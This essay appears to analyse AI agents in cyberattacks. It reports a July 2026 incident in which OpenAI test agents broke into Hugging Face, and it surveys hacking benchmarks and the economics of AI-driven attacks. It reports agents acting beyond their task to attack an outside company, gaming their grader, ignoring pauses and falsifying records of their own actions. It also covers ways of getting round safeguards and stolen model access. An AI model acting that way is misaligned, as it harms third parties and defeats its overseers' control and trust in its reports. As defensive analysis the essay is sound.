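Published accounts disagree about how long the attack lasted, mostly because they count from different events. Hugging Face followed its disclosure with a forensic timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, in which the company says it recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters of related activity. The actions run from 9 to 13 July, but the first two days cover the escape and the preparations on other people's systems. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes the timeline's opening, which says the attacker spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. That agrees with OpenAI's times, since 58 hours passed between the first disclosure of data on Saturday morning and the last recovered action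 on Monday afternoon.

| Length given | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 hours | OpenAI | From running code on one machine to control across several clusters |
| A weekend | Hugging Face | Movement through Hugging Face's internal systems |
| About two and a half days | Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by skybrian | All activity inside Hugging Face |
| 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by Schneier | All recovered actions, with the preparations elsewhere |
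| 7 to 13 July | Wijk and colleagues | The test runs from their restart to the lockout |

The actions were also spread unevenly across the days, with 7,677 of them, about 44 per cent, on Saturday 11 July, according to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

The accounts also differ on the number of attackers. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described a single agent framework, and the next day Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) referred to one model in its headline. Hugging Face's forensic timeline also refers to "the agent". On 1 September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported thousands of agents on the message board.

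The confusion is partly about whether to count models or agents. A single model can run as any number of agents at once, so "one model" was nearly right for most of the attack and is compatible with 700 agents. The confusion probably also arose because the investigators had different evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from logs on the outside application that the agents used as a base. In those logs, hundreds of agents that shared tools and stolen credentials would look much like one program. Only OpenAI had a separate transcript for each agent, so the best figures are those of Wijk and colleagues, who report about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands in all, most of which never found the board.

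The sources also disagree about the agents' goal. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI said the same in July. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn about the grader, and hoped that records of earlier test runs on Hugging Face would show how it worked. This explanation fits the evidence better, because many of the agents already had the correct flag and had concluded that their task had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's August summary also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the flag.

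### Was the story marketing?

Some security professionals doubted the story at first. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a SANS Internet Storm Center diary entry for network defenders, pointed out that an escaped model is flattering publicity for the company that built it, and advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone independent had corroborated it. The entry also noted that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards, and judged that the techniques were ordinary and only the autonomy was new.

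This was sensible advice in July, when OpenAI had given few details and, according to Fortune (2026), its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident. Corroboration came over the next five weeks. Hugging Face based its timeline on logs it had recovered itself, although OpenAI contributed to the document. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, examined more than 500 files that the attackers had left in public repositories. In August, Wijk and colleagues described the attack from the agents' own transcripts. OpenAI also disclosed that month the alert of 27 June and the decision to let the run continue, which it would have left out of an advertisement.

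The METR and Redwood investigation has weaknesses. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the published text. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to read most of them. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Agents had also falsified records of some of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was an obvious small test.

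These problems could change some of the details, such as how well the agents coordinated. They are unlikely to change the main findings, because the credentials and server names that OpenAI found matched those Hugging Face had found separately. The evidence establishes that hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion with no person directing them.

The intrusion doesn't show what the agents would have done with normal safeguards. OpenAI reports that agents with the instructions and software it uses in its products were over a hundred times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym, but this figure comes from its own preliminary experiments after the event. Later findings only partly support the diary's remark about mundane techniques. Hugging Face found that the agents moved through its network in a standard way, but the agents also discovered several zero-days.

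### Which assumptions the case contradicts

No person chose Hugging Face as the target or chose any of the moves against it, so the case contradicts the assumption that a human directs each step. Schneier asked how the incident differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from a laboratory. For a defender, the difference is that OpenAI's agents found new flaws in Hugging Face's systems during the attack and changed their plans when an attempt failed.

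The attack also didn't follow a single sequence. The usual attack stages describe the path of the most successful agents quite well, but on 11 July other agents were working on separate ways to extract data from the same servers. A defender who blocked one route would have left the others open. Hundreds of agents could move to a promising lead within hours, so attention was not scarce. Coordination caused some problems, including ignored pauses and overwritten work, but it was much easier than organising 700 people would have been.

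The case especially undermines the assumption that attackers need rest, as people do. The break-in started on a Saturday, and by early Sunday the agents had administrator-level access to several clusters. A team that works office hours would not have been back until Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The agents' skill shows that software can do expert work against a real company. But most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, and some had enough computing budget to work for days, so the intrusion doesn't prove that an ordinary criminal could have bought the same ability in July 2026.

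The intrusion did not test the assumption that attackers fear punishment, because there was no human attacker. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but continued anyway. That may reflect how OpenAI trained them, but it isn't evidence of how a person who deliberately ran such agents would weigh the risk of prison. Because the safeguards were off, the case also can't show how often a commercial model would refuse to help that person.

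The intrusion does not show how long a careful intruder could stay hidden. The agents encrypted much of what they sent, but they aimed almost all their deception at the test's grader. They also overloaded a server and left hundreds of files in public view. An attacker who wanted to remain inside Hugging Face would have drawn less attention. One who wanted money could have used the database credentials that these agents collected but had little use for.

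## What tests of automated attack measure

Nobody can rerun the break-in at Hugging Face with a weaker model or a more alert victim. Researchers can rerun tests, so tests are better evidence of how fast AI's hacking ability is growing and how much it costs to use. Most tests give the model isolated challenges, require a working exploit, or place the model in a simulated network. Tests that include more of an intrusion show more about real attacks but are harder to build.

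### Isolated challenges

An isolated challenge tests a single skill. Many are in the style of capture the flag, a hacking contest in which players look for a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking a weak cipher or working out what an unfamiliar program does. AISI grades its challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 of these challenges. Eighteen require little more than a technical background, and the hardest eight require more than ten years of security experience.

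Such challenges are quick to mark, but they can't show further progress once a model gets full marks. Cybench, a set of forty tasks from professional contests, was a hard test in 2024. As Ghanem recalls in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), agents working without hints solved only the tasks that the fastest human competitors had solved within eleven minutes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* now reports an average success rate of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on isolated challenges in network attack, and the same in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

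A high score on isolated tasks is also weak evidence that a model can finish an intrusion. On AISI's isolated tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, but in a simulated network it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going, but either problem would also stop a real attack.

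### Benchmarks that ask for a working exploit

Finding a software flaw is easier than exploiting it. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to Ghanem. But the systems only had to find and repair flaws, and a flaw that just crashes a program may be of little use to an intruder.

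ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July 2026, measures whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks built from real flaws. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and 193 the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the program's source code, usually a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Its exploit has to run code with privileges that the agent shouldn't have. A second AI agent then reads the record and rejects the attempt if the exploit used a different flaw, even if the first agent submitted the flag.

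In May 2026, with two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. None of the other four models solved more than 15. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model has since solved 42.4 per cent, which would be about 380 tasks. OpenAI may have allowed more time than Wang and colleagues did, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, but the increase is too large for time limits alone to explain.

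Counting only exploits that use the assigned flaw makes sense for comparing models, but it undercounts what an attacker could do, because an attacker can use any flaw that works. Mythos Preview submitted the correct flag on 226 tasks, and the judge rejected 69 of those. Sometimes the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. More rarely, it decided the assigned flaw was a dead end and searched the program for another.

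Those scores, however, come from programs with their standard protections switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched the protections on and reran the tasks that each model had solved, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Real software commonly has such protections, which helps defenders, but Mythos Preview's 45 remaining exploits show that the protections aren't enough by themselves.

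Some of the 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved may be impossible, since some flaws can't be turned into an exploit and the benchmark doesn't have a known solution for every task. If all 198 are impossible, a perfect attacker would score 78 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra has solved more than half of the solvable tasks. But an unsolved task may only need more time. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving tasks well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 stopped making progress within thirty minutes.

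NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar benchmark, ExploitBench, as a test of whether a model can build a complete exploit from a given vulnerability. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100 per cent, but according to noze, it scored 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The older flaws may have been easier, or the model may have learned about them in training. Whatever the reason, the lower score is the better guide to how Astra would do against a recently discovered flaw.

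### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. It has to decide where to go next, recover from its mistakes, and move from one machine to another, as a real intruder would. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company with about twenty machines. Its designers laid out an attack of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about twenty hours.

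In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, with two successes in ten attempts according to the news site gentic.news and three according to the article on Mythos.

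AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The range has separate Windows networks for corporate staff, administrators and researchers. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic detection software on its machines. The model starts without a login to any of the networks and has to gain administrative control of the research network.

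AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered some of the agents in the July intrusion, never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs. A week after its first report, AISI published results for two more models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, including tests on another small company network, Doing Life.

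| Range | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | None |
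| Doing Life | Claude Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 |

With so few runs, small differences could easily be due to chance. Three successes in ten runs are no evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better than Mythos 5. Twelve successes in twelve runs is a much stronger result, because a model with a true success rate of 75 per cent would have only about a 3 per cent chance of achieving it.

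The most important difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones is that Zero Energy has no planted way in. A range with a planted route tests whether a model can find what the designers hid. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy's designers wrote a threat model and had the network's security reviewed. The models therefore had to find weaknesses that these precautions had missed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen similar behavior on its earlier ranges.

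### What a run costs

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write). GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours, so both figures were about 60 per cent lower for the newer model. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

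These figures cover the computing. They leave out whatever an attacker would spend on choosing a victim, setting up servers and getting hold of a model that doesn't refuse. They also depend on how often a model succeeds:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{cost per run}}{\text{share of runs that succeed}}$$

An attacker has to pay for failed runs as well as successful ones. This adds little to the cost of a successful attack for GPT-6.2 Astra, which always succeeded, but it can add a lot for a less reliable model. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed runs, and a failed run costs about as much as a successful one, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten should expect to pay about $140 per success.

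A very cheap run can also be worthless to an attacker if it doesn't get far enough. In AISI's July comparison, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. V4-Pro usually completed fewer steps than the others, and an attacker can't make up for the missing steps by repeating the early ones.

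### From a score to a threat

After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). How worried an organisation should be depends on how well a result in a simulated network predicts what would happen in a real one.

The largest gap is that no human or AI was actively defending the network. Zero Energy's machines ran automatic protection, but no security team read the alerts or responded to the attack. This makes the models look more dangerous than they would be against an alert organisation. It's hard to say by how much, because no published range study appears to have tested an AI attacker against live defenders.

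The closest evidence comes from human attackers. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sent its own staff to attack two consenting organisations, and they got into both. The water facility quickly isolated the intruders and stopped them from going further, while the government organisation failed to act on its alerts. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that a range without defenders represents some real organisations fairly accurately and others poorly.

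AISI's ranges also don't penalize noise. A model can set off a hundred alerts and still get full marks, which again exaggerates the threat to a network that somebody is watching. Irregular tests evasion separately, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on those tests, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model is therefore much better at breaking in but not much better at staying unnoticed. Because noise doesn't lower a model's score on a range, its behavior there may understate how careful it could be if its instructions required it.

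The models also had more starting access than AISI intended. Zorz explains that a configuration mistake in Zero Energy's router let them reach protected services inside the network without first breaking into the machines on its edge. The results therefore overstate what an outsider could do, though this matters much less for an attacker who already has a foothold, such as a stolen password. The extra access did not make the range easy, assuming that GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which failed, had it too. Real networks also contain such mistakes, and this one was not caught in a professional design review.

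AISI made the range easier in two other ways. It turned off a Windows security feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature worked badly inside the simulation, and it left out security updates released from September 2026 onward. This may help to explain why Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", although AISI also describes its network as hardened. The two organisations tested different systems, so neither result refutes the other. The results leave it unclear whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of "Critical" hacking ability, which a model can meet by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI said before the release that it couldn't rule out that Astra met this definition.

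It's unclear whether the test network's size and tidiness make attacks easier or harder than they would be on a real one. The network, Zero Energy, is small, has no cloud services and has never had real employees. An old company network has forgotten servers and careless users, which give an attacker more ways in. But it also has many more machines to search and cloud security tools that the models didn't face, which make an attack harder.

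AISI ran all these models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public version of Astra. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful hacking requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. These rates are hard to convert into a rate of failed attacks, because an intrusion needs many requests to get through but an attacker can rephrase the ones that fail. When Wang and colleagues turned on OpenAI's filters, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 to write an exploit. Wang and colleagues had not disguised their requests, whereas the operators of GTG-1002 posed as security testers and split their attack into innocent-looking jobs. Testing without safeguards does not overstate what someone can do with a model that has none, which was the situation inside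 OpenAI in July.

Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. ExploitGym counts a failure on an impossible task like any other failure, and the scores of Wang and colleagues come from one attempt per task with a time limit, whereas an attacker can try again. Zorz also notes AISI's view that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a skilled human, so Zero Energy gives no estimate for a mixed team like GTG-1002's. Such a team could presumably do better than the model or the people alone.

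The weaknesses don't cancel out neatly. The results are a reasonable guide to what the best models can do inside a network where nobody responds to alerts. They are a much weaker guide when a competent team is on duty. The missing experiment is to run Zero Energy again with such a team and end the run when the team locks the model out.

### When criminals get the same ability

Safeguards stop mattering once a model of the same ability is free to download. How long that takes depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which their developers control. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the lag was six to seven months on cyber tasks (*Open-weight models*), longer than the average of four months it had found for AI ability in general.

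AISI's July estimate of the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from its isolated challenges and the seven-month figure from its ranges, so the two organisations roughly agree on complete attacks. The lag can look very different on a single test. On ExploitBench in July, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

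In July, AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the sudden progress that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By December, one open-weight model had nearly repeated it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new cyber ranges. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and AISI didn't have to modify it first.

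If open-weight models take another six to seven months to catch up with the Astra models, then by about June or July 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can beat Zero Energy. The date would be a little earlier if counted from Astra's release instead of AISI's report. According to Martin, the NCSC also expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. The June or July estimate could be wrong by months, since it assumes that the next jump will be as easy to copy as the last, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 has beaten Zero Energy yet.

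The lag gives the latest date by which criminals are likely to have the ability. Some will get it sooner by using prompts that bypass a closed model's safeguards, or by using stolen access, as GTG-50020 did. Criminals can already automate parts of an attack. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

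## Attack costs and the limits of human labour

A criminal who has a capable model still has to decide whom to attack. If the aim is money, an attack is only worthwhile when it brings in more than it costs. Many people and small organisations with weak defences have depended on this, mostly without knowing it.

In 2010, close to two billion people used the Internet and many neglected basic precautions, but only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research offered an economic explanation in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), based on how an attack's costs grow. The total cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on how many people the attacker tries to reach. The standard example is phishing, which uses fraudulent emails to trick people into giving up their passwords. Ten million phishing emails cost barely more to send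 than five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's talk.

A non-scalable attack requires work on each victim, so attacking twice as many people takes about twice as much work. An attacker who uses this method reaches far fewer people and has to make up for it by choosing victims who are worth much more than average. Most people are not worth that much, so they never face such an attack.

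Herley and his colleague Dinei Florêncio used the same reasoning in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) to explain why so many obvious weaknesses go unused. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. Security engineers usually judge a system by its weakest link, which makes sense when an attacker is determined to get into that particular system. But an attacker who targets a whole population can lose money overall even if the method sometimes works.

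### When an attack pays

Let *p* be the chance that an attack on one target succeeds, *v* the value of a success to the attacker, and *c* the cost of the attempt. The attack pays on average if

$$p \times v > c$$

Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, stresses that the cost of an attack includes the often forgotten work of finding a suitable victim and turning access into money.

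In an invented example, a furniture wholesaler's customer records are worth 20,000 dollars to a thief. A person attacking the company by hand spends 2,000 dollars' worth of time per attempt and has a 5 per cent chance of success. An AI agent has only a 2 per cent chance, but each attempt costs 150 dollars.

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (*p*) | 5% | 2% |
| Value of a success (*v*) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
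| Cost of an attempt (*c*) | $2,000 | $150 |
| Average result per attempt (*pv* − *c*) | $1,000 loss | $250 gain |
| Value at which an attack breaks even (*c*/*p*) | $40,000 | $7,500 |

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent spends $150 per attack and succeeds once in 50 attempts, so its owner profits on average from attacking companies worth more than $7,500 to the attacker. A human attacker would lose money on any company worth less than $40,000. The agent's $150 is close to the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost.

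Lower costs also let an attacker profit from less accurate targeting. Herley calls a target viable if the attack would work and make the attacker money. Suppose one company in 10,000 is viable, and an attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. The attacker then has to find some visible sign, such as the company's industry or size, that is about 500 times as common among viable companies as among the rest. Such signs are very hard to find. In the invented example, the person needs one success in ten attempts, so the sign would have to be about 1,000 times as common. The agent needs only one success in about 133, so a sign about 75 times as common would be enough.

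### Why small targets might lose their protection

The argument that AI agents put small targets at risk has three steps:

1. Many low-value targets are safe because an attack on them takes more labour than it would repay.
2. AI agents can do much of that labour more cheaply.
3. Attackers will therefore find many of those targets worth attacking.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) observed in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that attackers could put a lot of effort into one bank or use the same generic attack on millions of people, but could almost never combine that effort with that scale. Language models might let them do so, because a model can study each victim separately without using a person's time.

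Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same effort whether the program has a thousand users or a million, so attackers concentrate on popular programs. So do the honest researchers who might otherwise find the flaws in less popular ones first. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed that 19 were, and three of the flaws were serious. The model's work cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw, not counting the time the researchers spent on the 35 false alarms.

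They thought this was still too expensive for attackers, and the model couldn't build working exploits. The ExploitGym scores show that the second obstacle has largely gone.

AI can also increase *v*. Ordinary ransomware charges every victim for the return of their files, though that is rarely what a given victim would pay most for. Carlini and colleagues had a model read the emails of 150 employees of Enron, a collapsed energy company whose mail is public. The model inferred from one man's messages that he was having an affair, which a blackmailer could have used. Processing the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. They expected the price to fall, since GPT-4o mini was already over 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 had been at launch, and was better at finding passwords in the same emails.

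*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* also assumes an attacker who is mainly short of labour, and argues that agents can probe thousands of targets at "almost no additional cost". This is slightly overstated, because every attempt uses computing, so a thousand targets still cost about twice as much as five hundred. Agents make targeted attacks much cheaper but not scalable in Herley's sense, though at a few dollars per target the difference may not matter much to the victims.

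The condition fits governments poorly, because they can want a target for reasons that can't be measured in money. But they still have to pay people, and *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that cheaper labour will intensify competition between states as well.

### A campaign at fifty dollars a victim

Real figures became available in October 2026. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes a search by Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge. He looked for copies of Cairn, an open-source AI platform, that users had accidentally left open to the Internet. He found about two dozen in malicious use and could watch the agents work. The most prolific hacker he observed, a Chinese speaker, had launched agents against online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan on 25 September. In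 about three weeks, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies.

Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 of computing, or roughly $4 per attempt. About one attempt in twelve succeeded, so each success cost about $50. By the condition above, any site worth more than that to the attacker would repay the computing. The estimate leaves out the attacker's own time and servers, but even several times that figure would be far below the cost of a skilled person's labour.

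According to *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports* (Cross, 2026), NorForge concluded that smaller online shops had become financially viable targets for the first time. The evidence for this is mixed. Two smaller businesses confirmed the attacker had got in, but the named victims also included the farm equipment maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja. SharkNinja said the attack had reached only a separate site with product support information. The agents also seem to have found neglected parts of large companies' systems, which human attackers may have had just as little reason to search.

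The campaign is strong evidence that *c* has fallen, but weak evidence about *v*, because Reuters couldn't establish how much data the attacker took, if any. Cross reports that the agents left a way back in so that the attacker could later skim customers' payment cards, but the attacker had yet to earn any income from this.

### Turning access into money

Some of the protection that small targets enjoy comes from the difficulty of turning a break-in into money, rather than from the labour of getting in. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives the example of stolen bank passwords. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs a money mule, who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. Each mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. The supply of mules therefore limits how much thieves can steal, which helps to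 explain why stolen bank passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the balances they unlock. If agents tripled the number of stolen passwords, thieves with the same number of mules would earn no more.

This objection works well for bank accounts but less well for extortion, where the victim sends the money. Carlini and colleagues point out that criminals can already buy or rent tools for the ransom stage. The timing of the cost also helps the attacker. Call the cost of cashing out *m*. The attacker pays it only after a success, so the condition becomes

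$$p \times (v - m) > c$$

In the invented example, the agent's owner could spend up to 12,500 of the 20,000 dollars on mules, negotiators and middlemen and still break even. At a success rate of 2 per cent, each success takes an average of 50 attempts, so every dollar of labour per attempt adds 50 dollars to the cost of a success. Automating the attempts therefore saves a lot of money, even if people are still needed to cash out.

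Attackers may be limited more by how many people they can find than by what those people charge. An attacker with a hundred victims needs many more mules or buyers than one with five, and a flood of stolen records should lower the price of each one. Claims Journal also mentions a spree that the security firm Gambit documented in September 2026, in which an attacker used AI agents to break into 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 card records. An attacker who steals a card number may still be unable to charge the card. I expect the difficulty of cashing out to slow the growth of profits well before it makes small targets safe again.

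### What mistakes cost an attacker

AI models make many mistakes, but an attacker can tolerate a failure rate that would ruin a bank or a hospital. Carlini and colleagues argue that if 10 per cent of attempted exploits fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only 10 per cent of the value.

The reply holds for mistakes that only waste an attempt, but some mistakes do more damage. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied one such case. A Chinese-speaking attacker had instructed an agent that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to find and attack vulnerable systems. The agent started a file server in the attacker's home folder instead of an isolated one. This exposed the attacker's keys, target lists and records of the agent's sessions to anyone who looked, and Unit 42 found them. JadePuffer's lost encryption key was another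 damaging mistake.

The same case shows how much a lower *p* can matter, since even cheap attempts are worth nothing if none of them succeed. In a session in May 2026, the agent found 25,209 Chinese systems running one popular automation product. It sampled about 100, checked the versions on about 40, and found three that were vulnerable. It got into none of them because their settings blocked the attack. Meanwhile the attacker, using conventional methods, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

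Unit 42 thought the agent had narrowly failed and would have got into systems with weaker default settings. The NorForge campaign's success rate of one in twelve supports that judgement. But the campaign had different targets and a different setup, so comparing the two cases doesn't show how much agents improved between May and October.

### Computing that somebody else pays for

Computing is a real cost to attackers. Unit 42 believes the attacker it studied let the agent narrow the search from thousands of systems to a few dozen to save computing. An attacker who uses a commercial model also risks losing the account. In the same case, OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules, and OpenAI had disabled an account it linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings.

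The attacker relied on DeepSeek's model instead, and Unit 42 attributes this partly to those controls. Bans and refusals thus make the best closed models harder for criminals to use, but criminals can still turn to other models, and no provider can ban someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. NorForge's attacker seems to have used both DeepSeek and Claude Code, and kept the campaign going for three weeks.

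Attackers who steal access to somebody else's model avoid paying for it and avoid having their own accounts banned. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after "large language model". In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent built to do this, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. The agent looks for AI services that their owners have left open to the Internet and uses them to plan its attacks. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, and it had about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning for targets, breaking into websites, stealing databases and passwords, and controlling networks of hijacked machines.

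Stealing computing power can reduce *c* a great deal. Suppose computing makes up 130 of the 150 dollars that the hypothetical agent spends on each attempt. If the computing is stolen, *c* falls to 20 dollars, and the break-even value of a successful attack falls from 7,500 to 1,000 dollars. Alternatively, the attacker could keep targeting companies worth 20,000 dollars to it and break even with one success in a thousand attempts.

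Symantec's agent was also supposed to install programs that mine cryptocurrency on the victim's machine, which would make money without mules or negotiators. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that one such program seemed to be meant for the servers that run cameras. Such a machine probably earns very little, but it doesn't have to earn much because the computing is stolen.

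However, an attacker who relies on stolen computing has to keep finding open services, because owners may notice the bill or the slowdown and close them. The model on a forgotten server may also be weak, which lowers *p*. Nor can the attacker easily tell a real service from a decoy. Symantec caught the agent because its operators sent their full instructions to a decoy, which recorded them but didn't carry them out. The 100,000 actions are therefore a limit that the operators set, and nobody has shown that the agent came near it or made a profit. GTG-50020 is better evidence that attackers can run on stolen access, because its software attacked AI companies using keys taken from one of them.

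### Skill, attention and coordination

The labour that goes into *c* includes the skill to carry out each step, enough attention to follow every attack in progress, and, when several workers share a job, coordination between them. AI could relieve a shortage of one of these without relieving the others.

The evidence is clearest for human attention. Successful intrusions in the NorForge campaign typically took about 23 hours, so a hundred of them took about 2,300 hours, while three weeks contain 504. Nineteen people working 40 hours a week would have needed about three weeks to put in that time, not counting the failed attempts on more than a thousand other sites. Agents may work faster or slower than people, so this isn't an estimate of the staff they replaced, but one person could not have followed all those attacks. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of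 cyber attacks*, describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters".

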